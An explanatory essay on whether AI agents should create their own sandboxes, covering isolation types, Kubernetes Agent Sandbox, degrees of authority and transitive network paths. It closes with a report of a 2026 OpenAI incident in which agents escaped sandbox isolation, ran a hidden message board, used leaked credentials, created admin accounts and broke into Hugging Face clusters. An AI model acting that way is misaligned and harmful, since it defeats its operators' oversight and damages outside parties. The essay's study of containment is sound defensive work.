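# Should an AI agent be allowed to provision its own sandboxes?

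## What provisioning a sandbox involves

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by running commands and using software tools over many steps. It runs code that people mostly haven't read, so operators usually confine that code to a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine meant to limit what the code can affect. Provisioning a sandbox means creating it and setting its size, software, identity, storage, network access and lifetime.

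People used to do this work, or programs did it on fixed instructions. By 2026 several products let agents do it. Agent Sandbox, an open-source project for running sandboxes on clusters of machines, supplies client libraries so that, according to its *Documentation*, "agents and applications can create, query, and manage sandboxes". Cloudflare, a web hosting and security company, went further in June 2026, announcing in *Temporary accounts for AI agent deployments* that an agent could put code on its servers before any user had signed up.

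An agent that chooses these settings is doing part of a system administrator's job. A larger environment uses more of a shared pool of machines. Network access determines which other systems the environment's code can reach, and the service identity, the account the code acts under, determines what it is allowed to do on them.

An agent might have to test a software package on Windows and three versions of Linux (Debian, Fedora and Alpine) before a release. Installing the package changes the machine, so the agent needs a separate environment for each system, and someone or something has to create all four.

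### The agent, the harness and the control plane

A language model on its own only produces text. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The harness is the program that runs this loop. In their account, it combines the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and any stored memory into a prompt. The model answers with structured text that may name a tool and its arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and calls the model again, until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its maximum number of steps.

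When an agent "creates a sandbox", then, the model writes a request, and the harness or a service behind it carries the request out using a credential. Pirch and colleagues liken the harness to the kernel of an operating system and the model to an untrusted user whose actions the kernel must mediate. Current harnesses do not always live up to the comparison. In all four open-source agents that they tested, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so the controls had no protection of their own. (They left out managed coding agents, which they consider more tightly controlled.)

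This is one reason to place limits outside the harness, in the control plane, which is the set of systems that determine which environments exist and what they may reach. Many organisations use Kubernetes, an open-source system, to run containers across clusters. Its control plane receives requests through an orchestration API, checks them, and adjusts the cluster to match the ones it accepts. The environments sit on the other side of that API, so code can hold every privilege inside an environment without having an account on the control plane.

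### What an environment shares with its host

Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that controls access to memory, files and network connections. Other programs request that access through system calls. Types of sandbox differ mainly in which kernel handles these calls.

An ordinary container packages an application with its files and libraries but shares the host's kernel, which gives it a restricted view of the machine and filters its system calls. The confined code therefore makes its system calls to the same kernel that confines it, which leaves it, according to the gVisor project, "only one system call away from host compromise". Tighter filters reduce the danger, but they need tailoring to each workload, which is hard when an agent installs whatever its task requires.

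A virtual machine runs a complete second kernel. A hypervisor, the program that manages such machines, sits between that kernel and the host's, and the confined code can reach the host only through a narrow set of events that the hypervisor handles. The gVisor developers call virtual machines the "gold standard" of isolation, but they note that the host has to set aside resources for each machine and boot a full kernel in it.

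gVisor itself sits between the two designs. It is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program in user space, where applications run, and it reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems and network functions in the programming language Go. If a confined program asks for its own process number, gVisor looks the number up in its own table and the host kernel never receives the question. Some requests do lead gVisor to make a limited call to the host, but it never passes the program's own call through. An attacker would have to break both gVisor and the host kernel, and the two share no code. In return, users accept gVisor's slower system calls and some incompatibility, because it does not implement every Linux function. The weighing of costs here is the project's own, and a vendor of virtual machines might weigh them differently. The account of which kernel answers is standard.

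The type of sandbox matters for the testing agent. Debian, Fedora and Alpine containers have different files and tools but can share one Linux kernel, which is enough for testing most packages. A package that depends on a particular kernel version needs a virtual machine. Under gVisor, a test might fail because of a missing system call even if nothing is wrong with the package. Testing on Windows requires a Windows kernel, so a Linux container won't work, with or without gVisor.

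Strong isolation also does not block access that somebody granted on purpose. The gVisor developers warn that an attacker who takes over a confined application still has whatever access the sandbox's configuration allows. A virtual machine with a powerful service identity and an open network can therefore do more harm than a plain container with neither. Whoever provisions the sandbox decides both its service identity and its network access.

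### A creation request in Kubernetes Agent Sandbox

Agent Sandbox's *Overview* describes a project under SIG Apps, a Kubernetes special interest group. The project manages environments but leaves isolation to ordinary containers, gVisor, or Kata Containers, which runs a workload in a lightweight virtual machine.

Provisioning in Agent Sandbox involves four kinds of object. A Sandbox is the environment itself, a single pod (Kubernetes' unit of one or more containers that run together) with a stable network name and, optionally, storage that survives restarts. A SandboxTemplate is a reusable specification for such pods. A SandboxWarmPool keeps a number of Sandboxes from one template running in advance, to cut the wait for a new one. A SandboxClaim is a request for a Sandbox from a pool. Agent Sandbox's *Warm Pool Quickstart* labels the template "admin-owned" and the claim "user-facing". This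 division matters when the user is an agent, because the agent would request sandboxes while an administrator controlled their specification.

Suppose an administrator has written a Fedora template and set up a pool of two Sandboxes based on it. The testing agent calls a tool that passes the pool's name to the creation function described in Agent Sandbox's *Python SDK Reference*. The function submits a SandboxClaim to the orchestration API. The project's controller, a program that watches for such objects, assigns the claim a ready Sandbox. The claim takes ownership of the Sandbox from the pool, and the pool starts a replacement. The function waits up to 180 seconds by default, then returns a handle that lets the harness run commands there. If the pool has no Sandbox ready, the controller may build a new one for the claim, according to Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent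 Sandbox on GKE* (GKE is Google's hosted version of Kubernetes).

The Agent Sandbox API reference lists which object carries each setting, and so who controls it:

| Setting | Who sets it | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Pool to draw from | Requester, in the claim | None; every claim must name a pool |
| Expiry time | Requester, in the claim | No expiry |
| Labels on the running pod | Requester, with approved prefixes only | None |
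| Environment variables | Requester, if the template permits | The system rejects a claim that sets any |
| Additional storage | Requester, if the template permits | The system rejects a claim that asks for any |
| Software, size, type of isolation | Administrator, in the template | Ordinary cluster settings |
| Kubernetes credential inside the pod | Administrator, in the template | Absent |
| Network access | Administrator, in the template | Inbound only from the project's router; outbound only to the public internet |
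| Number of environments kept ready | Administrator or automatic scaling, in the pool | One |

By default, code in the new environment gets no Kubernetes credential unless the template's owner allows it, so it cannot use one to request more environments. The default restrictions on egress, the traffic that leaves an environment, are looser. Google Cloud describes its managed version as "Default Deny". The open-source default blocks internal addresses but leaves the public internet open, so an administrator who wants tighter restrictions has to write the rules.

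The requester sets a sandbox's expiry time, and a sandbox without one lasts until someone deletes it. The template has no expiry field, so an administrator who wants a maximum lifetime must impose it by other means. Labels matter because other parts of a cluster use them to decide how to treat a pod. The Agent Sandbox release notes of June 2026 list a change that stops requesters from overriding reserved labels, "to prevent privilege escalation and sandbox hijacking".

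All of this assumes that the requester must use claims. The same API also lets a requester create a Sandbox directly and write the whole pod specification, including the software, size, type of isolation and service identity. The template supplies the network rules and withholds the credential, so a directly created Sandbox gets neither protection automatically. Permission to create Sandboxes is therefore a much larger grant than permission to create claims, even though the two may look similar in a configuration file.

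In the introduction that Kubernetes published in March 2026, the claim names a template, and Google's overview still describes it that way. In the current open-source version of the project, the claim names a pool, and the pool names the template. In both versions, the requester chooses from options that someone else defined.

### Five degrees of authority

"Allowed to provision" can mean several things. An agent's authority over environments falls into five degrees, from least to most:

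- No authority. People create the environments and the agent works in whatever it finds. An engineer sets up all four test systems in advance, or the agent tests on the one it has.
- Creation by the harness. Ordinary software creates environments for the agent by fixed rules, and the model chooses nothing. The harness reads a list of four target systems and starts one environment for each.
- Requests from a template. The agent decides when it needs an environment and which approved kind, but not what the environment contains. It asks for a Fedora sandbox, and later for a second one because the first test left files behind.
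- Configuration within limits. The agent also sets some properties, inside bounds that it cannot change. It might ask for more memory for a large build, or for a storage volume to hold test results.
- Administration. The agent can change the control plane's own rules: the templates, the permissions and the limits. It could write a new template for an operating system that nobody had listed.

Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* gives a worked example of a harness creating sandboxes. The AI company Anthropic runs the model and the agent's loop on its own systems and places the agent's tool calls in a queue. A small program in the customer's cluster, the dispatcher, polls the queue, creates a SandboxClaim for each item of work and tells the assigned pod which session to serve. The pod serves only that session, and the controller then deletes the pod. The dispatcher runs no code from the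 model. That code runs in the pod, which holds no Kubernetes credential, so whatever commands the model issues, it has no credential of its own with which to request a second pod.

A template's owner can let an agent configure sandboxes, not just request them, by allowing claims to add environment variables or storage. Another option is to let the agent create Sandboxes directly and have the control plane check each request first. Under an example policy from Agent Sandbox, the agent can write its own specification, but the control plane rejects any Sandbox that does not use gVisor.

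Administration is the largest step up because the agent can then rewrite the limits, including its own. At every lower degree, someone else writes them. An administering agent can also change environments it did not create. According to the Agent Sandbox reference, all Sandboxes from one template share a single network policy, so one edit changes network access for every environment already running from that template.

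An agent's degree of control over provisioning depends on what its credentials permit, regardless of its instructions. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox* instructs readers to obtain the Kubernetes Engine Admin role to create and manage sandboxes. That is a reasonable shortcut for an engineer trying out the product, but an agent working under the same account would hold administrative authority even if it only requested environments from a template.

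### What provisioning is not

Running code inside a sandbox is not provisioning, however much power the code has there. Docker, a container software company, sells a product that gives each agent a small virtual machine. Docker's *Security model* describes an agent that has full control inside that machine, including administrator rights, but no access to the host's container engine. Such an agent can install or delete anything in its environment but cannot change the environment's limits.

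Starting a subagent, a further agent that takes over part of the task, is also different from provisioning a sandbox. A subagent may work in its parent's existing sandbox, while the testing agent's new Fedora environment may run only an installation script, with no model. Some harnesses may start a new environment for every subagent, but whether to allow new subagents and whether to allow new environments are still separate decisions.

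An agent provisions a sandbox through an interface built for that purpose, using permissions someone granted. In an escape, code gets past a sandbox's boundary against the operator's intention. The outcomes can look alike, since the agent's code ends up running somewhere new in both cases, but the remedies differ. An escape calls for repairing the boundary, while provisioning that went too far calls for narrower permissions and may not involve a technical flaw.

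### Hard cases

Claiming an environment from a warm pool counts as provisioning, even though the environment was already running and the agent did not create it. The agent gains the use of one more machine, and the pool builds another to replace it.

An agent that starts a container inside its own virtual machine is harder to classify. Software tests often need this, and Docker's product supports it by running a separate container engine inside each virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains that every container the agent starts with that engine stays within the virtual machine. The containers share the machine's kernel, and its network policy applies to their traffic. The agent therefore administers the inner engine but has no authority over the outer one. A degree of authority always applies to a particular control plane, and from the host owner's perspective this agent is only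 running code in a sandbox.

The answer changes if the request reaches the host. Docker notes an exception for tool servers, programs that offer an agent extra functions, when they run locally on the host. If such a server starts a container, the container runs on the host's engine with the host's permissions and without the sandbox's protection. The agent's request may be very similar in both cases. Docker's *Architecture* also lists an older arrangement in which a container connects directly to the host's engine, and recommends it only for trusted tools. That connection would let an agent administer the host's containers.

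Accounts with outside hosts fit the scheme least well. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents* (Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque) describes a service that Cloudflare launched in June 2026. An agent without an account learns of the temporary option from the output of the company's command-line tool. Cloudflare then creates an account, issues a credential and returns a link that a person can use to take over the account. Nobody has to sign up or approve anything first. The agent can redeploy any number of times within 60 minutes, after which Cloudflare deletes the account unless someone has claimed it. Willison (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 build a small web application and reported, in a piece also titled *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, that the temporary deployment worked as advertised.

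The agent has gained a new place to run code, with an identity, a network connection and a lifetime. Cloudflare runs a Worker there, which is a small program rather than a full container or virtual machine, so the agent couldn't use it to test a package on Fedora. In every other respect this is provisioning, but the operator's control plane was not involved. An agent with no authority in its operator's cluster could still obtain the account if its sandbox had the tool and could reach Cloudflare. Cloudflare sets the limits that apply, and the operator can itself prevent this by restricting egress.

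Outside accounts need not be anonymous. In April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) and the payments company Stripe introduced another way for an agent to open an account, on behalf of a user already signed in to Stripe. Stripe vouches for the user's identity, the user must accept Cloudflare's terms, and the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider unless the user raises the limit. This is close to configuration within limits, enforced by two outside companies, and a named person is responsible for the account. However, the cap applies only to spending, so it does not restrict the agent's use of free services.

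## The case for letting agents create environments

The argument for letting agents create their own environments has four premises. Separate, short-lived environments limit damage better than one shared machine. Agents need more environments than people can supply, and need them sooner. An agent that can't get a new environment works on a shared machine instead, often one that holds powerful credentials. Operators can limit an agent's power to create environments. If all four are true, a limited permission makes an agent both safer and more useful.

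The main objection to the argument is that much of the evidence comes from systems in which ordinary software creates the environments without input from the agent.

### Separate environments limit damage

*Scaling Managed Agents* describes the problems Anthropic had when its hosted agents kept the harness, the session log and the sandbox in one container. Code written by the model ran beside the credentials, so a single successful prompt injection (text planted to redirect a model) could expose them. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness and the log out of the container, which made the container replaceable.

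Long-lived machines have a similar weakness. In Anthropic's basic setup for customers who run their own sandboxes, worker processes stay up and take one session after another. Agent Sandbox's developers point out that each worker holds a key to the work queue and all its sessions share one working directory. If each session instead has its own pod, which disappears afterwards, a compromise of that pod should affect only one session.

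Cleaning a used environment is an imperfect substitute for starting a new one. In *Sandman*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the service that creates sandboxes when Amazon trains coding agents. They found that the usual Git commands for discarding changes don't restore a whole environment, so they recorded the state of files, packages and processes at the start and compared it after each use. On one set of programming tasks, 8 of 64,199 checks indicated that a fresh sandbox was needed, compared with 23.7% on another set. The comparison also misses changes to anything that wasn't recorded at the start.

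Containers that share a kernel are not fully separate. According to Cognition's *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026), one compromised session can reach the files, credentials and connections of every other container. This somewhat overstates the risk, since an attacker would first have to break the kernel. Cognition has a commercial interest in the claim too, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, that runs each session in a virtual machine. Accidents can also crash a kernel. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek did so by triggering a bug during an ordinary file search. Another agent ran a command with endless output, which took up tens of gigabytes of storage.

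New environments also help only if their settings take effect. Amazon's engineers checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outbound access, and all six reached the internet because only a modified version of the service installed the rule that blocks outbound access. The service now applies the label only if it also installs the rule.

### Agents need more environments than people can supply

Reinforcement learning uses the most sandboxes. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks many times and a program uses the scores to adjust the model. Each attempt at a coding task needs its own copy of the software project, and scoring the result may need another. Amazon's service created 3.13 million sandboxes for 122 training runs between 3 and 17 October 2026, or about 26,000 per run. Demand in one group of runs averaged 1.8 new sandboxes a second but reached 132 in one second when two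 runs started together.

DeepSeek's numbers are larger still. Huang and colleagues describe a unit of about 160 machines that serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day. At its peak it runs about 380,000 at once and creates more than 5,000 a second. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes. Among smaller projects, *InfiX-V1* (2026) describes over 100,000 sandboxes across one model's training and evaluation, and the *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that supports tens of thousands at once. These are all developers' accounts of their own systems, but even if they greatly overstate the numbers, there would still be far too many environments for people to create by hand.

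Most of the published start-up figures for Agent Sandbox come from Google, which launched the open-source project and sells a hosted version. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) announced the project. Three other Google posts promote the hosted version: *Introducing Agent Sandbox* (Royal, 2025), *What's new in GKE at Next '26* (Bradstock and Singh, 2026) and *Agent Sandbox on GKE is now available for everyone* (Royal and Hockin, 2026). None of the four posts explains how Google took the measurements.

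| Source | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Google, November 2025 | Start from a pre-warmed pool in under one second | Google, for the open-source project |
| Agent Sandbox, undated | Assignment of a pre-warmed pod in "well under a second" | Open-source project |
| Royal, November 2025 | Start in under one second, up to 90% better than a cold start; snapshots cut starts from minutes to seconds | Vendor |
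| Bradstock and Singh, April 2026 | 300 sandboxes a second, each in under one second | Vendor |
| Royal and Hockin, May 2026 | 300 a second per cluster, with 90% of allocations within 200 milliseconds | Vendor |
| Yan and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,124 of 10,000 simultaneous requests succeeded with the default client; all 10,000 succeeded after Amazon added pacing and retries | Amazon, which built an alternative |

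Amazon's tuned configurations of Agent Sandbox took four to nine minutes to deliver the 10,000 sandboxes. This doesn't refute Google's figures, because Google counts allocations from a pool, while Amazon timed each request until the sandbox had run its first command, including queueing time. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they tuned their own system more. Their result still shows that a large burst can fail at the shared control plane even when the machines have spare capacity. One of Amazon's evaluations, run without pacing, disrupted environment creation for other teams' jobs.

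In Amazon's training experiments, pre-warming a pool of sandboxes cut the typical wait for a scoring sandbox from 6.2 seconds to 0.12, but it raised reserved processor time to 2.46 times the on-demand total, mostly because sandboxes sat idle. The experiments did not establish a lasting gain in training speed. Google's hosted product reduces the overhead by keeping some machines suspended and using them to refill the pool.

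A warm pool also helps only when somebody has predicted which environment the agent will need, because each ready sandbox contains one set of software. Otherwise, the agent has to wait for a new sandbox. In one set of Amazon's records, the median creation time was 4.1 seconds when the machine already had the software and 17.4 seconds when it had to fetch it.

Whether such delays matter depends on the work. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) found that the slowest of four kinds of environment took up to 110 times as long to start as the fastest. The gap between a cloud virtual machine and a hosted sandbox shrank to about 1.9 times on a realistic coding task, because the work itself took most of the time. The researchers work at Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, the fastest kind in their test, but readers can easily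 check their calculation that one extra second per attempt adds 278 hours of machine time over a million attempts.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, Google Cloud says coding assistants, whose users are waiting at a screen, need an environment in under a second, while background agents can wait a few seconds and scheduled research can wait much longer. A person creating each environment would be too slow for the first two, but might manage an overnight research task that needs three machines.

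### What an agent does without a new environment

The evidence that refusing an agent's request for a sandbox pushes work onto shared machines is indirect. Anthropic's early container and the long-lived workers are examples of sharing, but both were shared because that was the simplest design, not because anyone had refused a request. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* starts new customers on one always-on worker and warns them to keep their main API key off it, because the agent's tool calls could read the key.

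The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose the testing agent from the previous section needs a clean Fedora system and can't create one itself. It can stop and ask for one, or it can install the package on the machine it already has, along with whatever earlier tests left there. If that machine belongs to an engineer, it may also hold the engineer's credentials.

But an agent that isn't allowed to create environments can still be given them. If somebody else supplies a clean Fedora system in time, the agent has no reason to use the shared one. A new environment also doesn't remove broad credentials if the agent keeps the same access there.

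### An operator can bound the power

DeepSeek's platform is an example of bounded permission. An operator groups resources into projects, each with a quota (a cap on what it may hold) and rules about who may do what. An authorised agent can create a subproject, give it part of the quota and grant permissions inside it. The agent can't grant a permission it lacks, and the subproject can't exceed the parent's limits. For example, an agent with a quota of 100 sandboxes could divide them among five subprojects, but the subprojects together couldn't hold more than 100.

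This is attenuation, the rule that delegated authority may be narrower than the delegator's own but never wider. DeepSeek applies the same rules and interface to people and agents. The design shows that an operator can set such limits for a very large system, but Huang and colleagues, who measured the platform's speed and memory use, report no test of whether agents stayed within the limits.

### The objection: the harness can do the creating

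An opponent can accept that separate environments are safer and that people can't create them quickly enough, and still oppose letting agents create them, because the harness can do so at any scale without giving the model a credential or a choice. The agent is still isolated, and an attacker who takes control of it gains no power to create environments.

The previous section's example of a dispatcher, which combines the self-hosted version of Anthropic's Managed Agents with Agent Sandbox, follows this pattern. In full, it works in five steps:

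1. A developer starts a session, and Anthropic's systems add it to the customer's work queue.
2. The dispatcher finds the session in the queue and claims a sandbox from a warm pool.
3. The sandbox started before anyone knew which session it would serve, so a program inside it waits for instructions. The dispatcher looks up the sandbox's address and sends it the identifiers of the session and the work item. The developers call this "late binding".
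4. A worker program in the sandbox acknowledges the work item and downloads the files that the agent needs. The model, Claude, requests tool calls, and the worker runs each one and returns the result.
5. When the session goes idle, the worker exits and the controller deletes the sandbox.

Each work item is a whole session, so a session gets one sandbox however many commands the model issues. The number of sandboxes in use depends on how many sessions developers have started. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* explains that the customer sets the sandbox's size and software. The customer also controls the network. Agent Sandbox's developers recommend allowing incoming traffic only from the dispatcher and outgoing traffic only to Anthropic's service and the cluster's name lookup. The model chooses only what to run inside the sandbox.

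This design still leaves decisions for the operator. The sandbox holds no credential for the cluster, but in the Agent Sandbox version it holds the key to the work queue. Anthropic's *Security model* advises customers who run untrusted code to consider a separate queue for each trust boundary, so that one key doesn't cover all users' sessions. A work item can also carry a secret for a single session, which the worker uses in place of the key. Anthropic doesn't inspect the customer's software or restrict its outbound traffic, so a careless operator could give every session open network access even if no agent asked for it.

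The large training systems also support the objection. At Amazon, the training software requests every sandbox, and the sandboxes hold no Kubernetes credential. Even the service that creates them can't write network policies. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a training system that starts a fresh sandbox for every attempt and controls the network from a separate component that the agent can't modify. These systems account for most of the volume reported above, so the volume alone is no reason to let agents create their own sandboxes.

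The approach works outside training too. *Minions*, from the payments company Stripe, describes coding agents that each start on a pre-warmed machine, ready in 10 seconds, with no access to production systems or the internet. Because of that isolation, Stripe lets the agents run without human approval of each step.

Software may also be better at cleaning up. In one of Amazon's stress tests, requests that callers had abandoned still produced sandboxes. At the peak, there were at least 4,181 more sandboxes than agents to use them. Amazon's engineers fixed this by making the service responsible for each sandbox until it is deleted, even if the caller gives up. An agent that created its own sandboxes and then ran out of time would also leave unused sandboxes behind, unless something outside the agent took responsibility for them.

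### When the harness approves every request

A harness can hold the provisioning credential and still let the model decide when to create a sandbox. Anthropic's hosted version of Managed Agents starts a session without waiting for a container, and the model creates one through a tool call if the work requires it. If the container fails, the harness passes the error to the model and can build another from a standard recipe if the model decides to retry.

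Anthropic reports that the median wait for a session's first output fell by roughly 60%, and the wait at the 95th percentile by over 90%. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) attributes the shorter waits to letting the model begin before its container is ready, and to skipping the container in sessions that never run a tool.

The model's choices now determine when a container appears and, if the harness never refuses, how many appear. Ramp, a financial software company, may be close to that position. Modal, which supplies Ramp's sandboxes, says in *Running background agents in production* that Ramp's coding agent, Inspect, can start child sessions, each in its own sandbox, to work across several code repositories. ZenML's *Building a Custom Background Coding Agent with Cloud-Based Sandboxes* (2026) describes the number of concurrent sessions as unlimited. If that is literally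 true, software creates every sandbox without limiting the total.

If a harness grants every request for a sandbox, the model still effectively decides whether one is created. The harness does limit what the model receives, because a standard recipe doesn't allow an identity with more permissions or a more open network. But an agent that can only request environments from a template is limited in the same way. The two arrangements therefore give the model almost the same authority, and a quota would improve both.

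### When the need appears during the task

The second reply is that people who write fixed rules may not foresee what a long task will require. *EnvAgent* (2026) describes a group of agents that set up scientific software. One agent writes a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for building a container. Another builds and runs the container in isolation and collects the errors, and a third uses them to revise the Dockerfile. A fixed rule could not have supplied the right specification, because nobody knows it at the start.

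DeepSeek uses agents in the same way, on a larger scale. Huang and colleagues call it "impractical" to build by hand all the environments that training requires, so agents build them interactively. An agent can save a snapshot of its sandbox's disk at any point, and the platform can later restore the snapshot as a new sandbox. A separate internal platform checks the quality of each environment before it is used for training. The agents that build environments work under different accounts from the agents that later do the tasks, which helps keep reference answers from leaking.

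An agent may also have an unforeseen need for new sandboxes when it wants to explore several solutions. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) extends gVisor to copy a running sandbox, including its files, memory and running programs. The copies share data until one changes it. An agent that has spent an hour reproducing a fault could then try three repairs from the same starting point. Someone writing a rule before the task began couldn't predict when the agent would reach that point, or how many repairs would be worth trying.

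In other tasks, the agent has to find out how many parts the work has. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that starts, monitors and stops other agents, each in its own virtual machine. One suggested task is a security audit with a session for each service or package, run ten at a time. The user sets that limit, but the agent has to read the code to find out how many sessions the audit needs. Because each agent gets its own machine, letting the coordinator start agents also lets it create environments.

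Anthropic gives a more general reason to distrust fixed rules. A harness contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and these "can go stale as models improve". Its engineers had added a workaround because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it neared the limit of its working memory. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the workaround became useless. This is a good argument against rules that make up for a model's weakness, but a poor one against security limits, which matter more as a model becomes more capable. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion about credentials. Its engineers didn't want to rely on a token with narrow permissions being harmless if a smarter model had it, so they stored tokens where the model couldn't get them.

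### Which tasks need the permission

The objection holds when someone can say before the work starts how many environments it will need and what kind, but not when the agent has to find this out during the work.

| Task | When the need becomes known | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluation runs | Before the run | No authority |
| A well-defined change to one codebase | Before the task | No authority |
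| Tests on a known list of systems | Before the task | No authority |
| An audit or migration in many parts | After the agent has counted the parts | Requests from a template, up to a quota |
| Comparing several repairs to a live system | When the agent reaches the fault | Copies of its own sandbox, up to a quota |
| Building an environment for unfamiliar software | After failed attempts | Configuration within limits |

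In the last three rows, the agent needs to influence what gets created but doesn't need the control plane's credential. A harness or another service can check the agent's request against the limits and carry it out. None of the tasks requires the agent to change templates, permissions or quotas.

The testing agent could start with no authority to provision sandboxes, because its four systems are known in advance. Suppose the package then fails on Fedora, and the agent suspects an older version of a library. It needs a second Fedora sandbox that wasn't planned. If a Fedora template exists and the agent has quota left, it can request the sandbox and install the older library itself. It would need authority to configure the environment only if the template couldn't accommodate the test.

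## Networks between environments and the July 2026 OpenAI incident

Agents can become connected even when none of them is allowed to provision anything. In mid-2026, OpenAI was running training and evaluation tasks in sandboxes that its own software created. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages between sandboxes, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents also created privileged workloads, administrator accounts and public entry points in OpenAI's systems.

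The incident shows how environments that each appear isolated can form a network, and what agents can build once they hold credentials for a control plane. It isn't evidence of what happens when an operator gives agents permission to provision sandboxes, because these agents broke into the systems they used.

### Isolating one environment and isolating a set

An environment is isolated if the code inside it can reach only what the operator has approved. A set of environments is isolated if each one is isolated and no chain of approved connections leads somewhere the operator meant to rule out. Isolating a set is harder because connections that are harmless individually can together form such a chain.

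Suppose that sandbox A has no internet access but can reach an internal service that supplies software packages. The package service does have internet access, because it has to download the packages. If code in A can get the service to forward other requests, A has a route to the internet. This is a transitive path, a connection that runs through something in between. Sandbox B uses the same service, so there may also be a path between the two sandboxes:

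- Sandbox A → package service → public internet
- Sandbox A → package service → sandbox B

Someone who checks each environment separately will miss both paths:

| Checked on its own | Approved connections | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox A | Package service | No internet access and no link to B |
| Sandbox B | Package service | No internet access and no link to A |
| Package service | Both sandboxes and the internet | Needs all three to do its job |

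Every finding is correct. To find the paths, the inspector has to draw all the environments and services in one diagram, add an arrow for each approved connection, and follow the arrows as far as they go. If ten sandboxes can all write to and read from a single shared service, that service indirectly connects all 45 pairs of sandboxes, even if a firewall blocks all direct traffic between them.

The arrows show which paths are possible, but a service completes a path only if it passes something on. Reaching the internet requires a service that forwards requests, while agents in separate sandboxes need only a place where one can write and another can read. Firewall rules don't show whether a service allows either kind of path, because installing a library and leaving a note may use the same approved connection.

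The two sandboxes don't have to run at the same time to be connected. An agent can leave a file in shared storage, and another agent can read it after the operator has deleted the first agent's sandbox. Short sandbox lifetimes limit the damage inside an environment, but they don't prevent this kind of connection.

An agent allowed to provision sandboxes can itself add to the network. Suppose the testing agent works in a sandbox without internet access and requests a Fedora sandbox from a template that allows internet access. If both sandboxes can use the same storage volume, the agent can download a file in the new one and read it in the old one. An administrator approved the template and may have reviewed the agent's original sandbox, but nobody approved the combination. Agent Sandbox's default network rules leave a similar gap, because two sandboxes that can't contact each other directly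 could still exchange files through an outside website.

### OpenAI's sandboxes and their shared services

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident describes a research system that gave each training or evaluation run its own container and controlled the container's network access separately. Depending on the work, some runs had no internet access, and others could fetch web content through a shared cache under central controls.

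The containers got software packages from Artifactory, a JFrog package repository that OpenAI hosted itself, so that agents could install what they needed without contacting public sites directly. Many of the containers held the same Artifactory credential.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, says the company meant agents in most of these runs to work separately from one another. It also confirms that the package service had its own internet access for downloading packages. OpenAI had therefore built the arrangement in the diagram above, with a very large number of sandboxes around one service.

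### What the agents created between May and July

The first known message dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't get. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file and left a note in the package service asking for it. The next day, other agents came across notes of this kind, and over time the notes grew into a message board. According to OpenAI, the agents didn't have to exploit a flaw to build the board, because the shared credential that let them fetch packages also let them leave files.

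On 26 May, agents used the package service to reach the internet, relying in part on information from the board. The same day, agents in an unrelated run that already had internet access through the web cache set up a small relay application on Hugging Face's hosting service, which could pass requests to other websites. They did this using six Hugging Face credentials they had found, which users had exposed publicly. Five minutes after setting up the relay, they sent a web search through it. Fifteen minutes later, they used it to set up a second relay under another user's account.

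OpenAI has no evidence that these relays played any part in the July attack. Like the temporary Cloudflare accounts described earlier, they let agents run code outside the operator's control plane, but the Hugging Face accounts belonged to people who hadn't agreed to this use.

A month later, on 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the package service and created two administrator accounts. They were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The volume of their activity made the service unavailable on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, and stopped giving the shared credential to new research environments. The rebuild also erased the board. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents had regained internet access and started new boards.

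Staff from METR, which evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, then studied what happened on the main board. They published a joint report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that 53 agents had posted on the board within three hours of its first message. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files.

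On 9 July, agents took control of a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal. Modal's own platform was not breached, and the customer's application required no login. The sandbox gave the agents more flexible internet access than the package service did, and they used it as a base for their later actions. They also stored files and credentials in an account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, after finding that account's credentials exposed in public.

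An agent found 14 more exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the board. By the following afternoon, agents were running code on Hugging Face's production servers, and they eventually ran it in 41 of the server processes that handle datasets. They went from one such process to administrative access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

Early on 12 July, the agents created a privileged pod in one of these clusters, with access to the files and network of the machine it ran on. Shortly afterwards they created a pod in a second cluster. That evening, they enrolled the sandbox rented from Modal in Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face's network rules were supposed to block access to its source code from outside the network, but the rented sandbox was now inside it, and the agents used it to copy private code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

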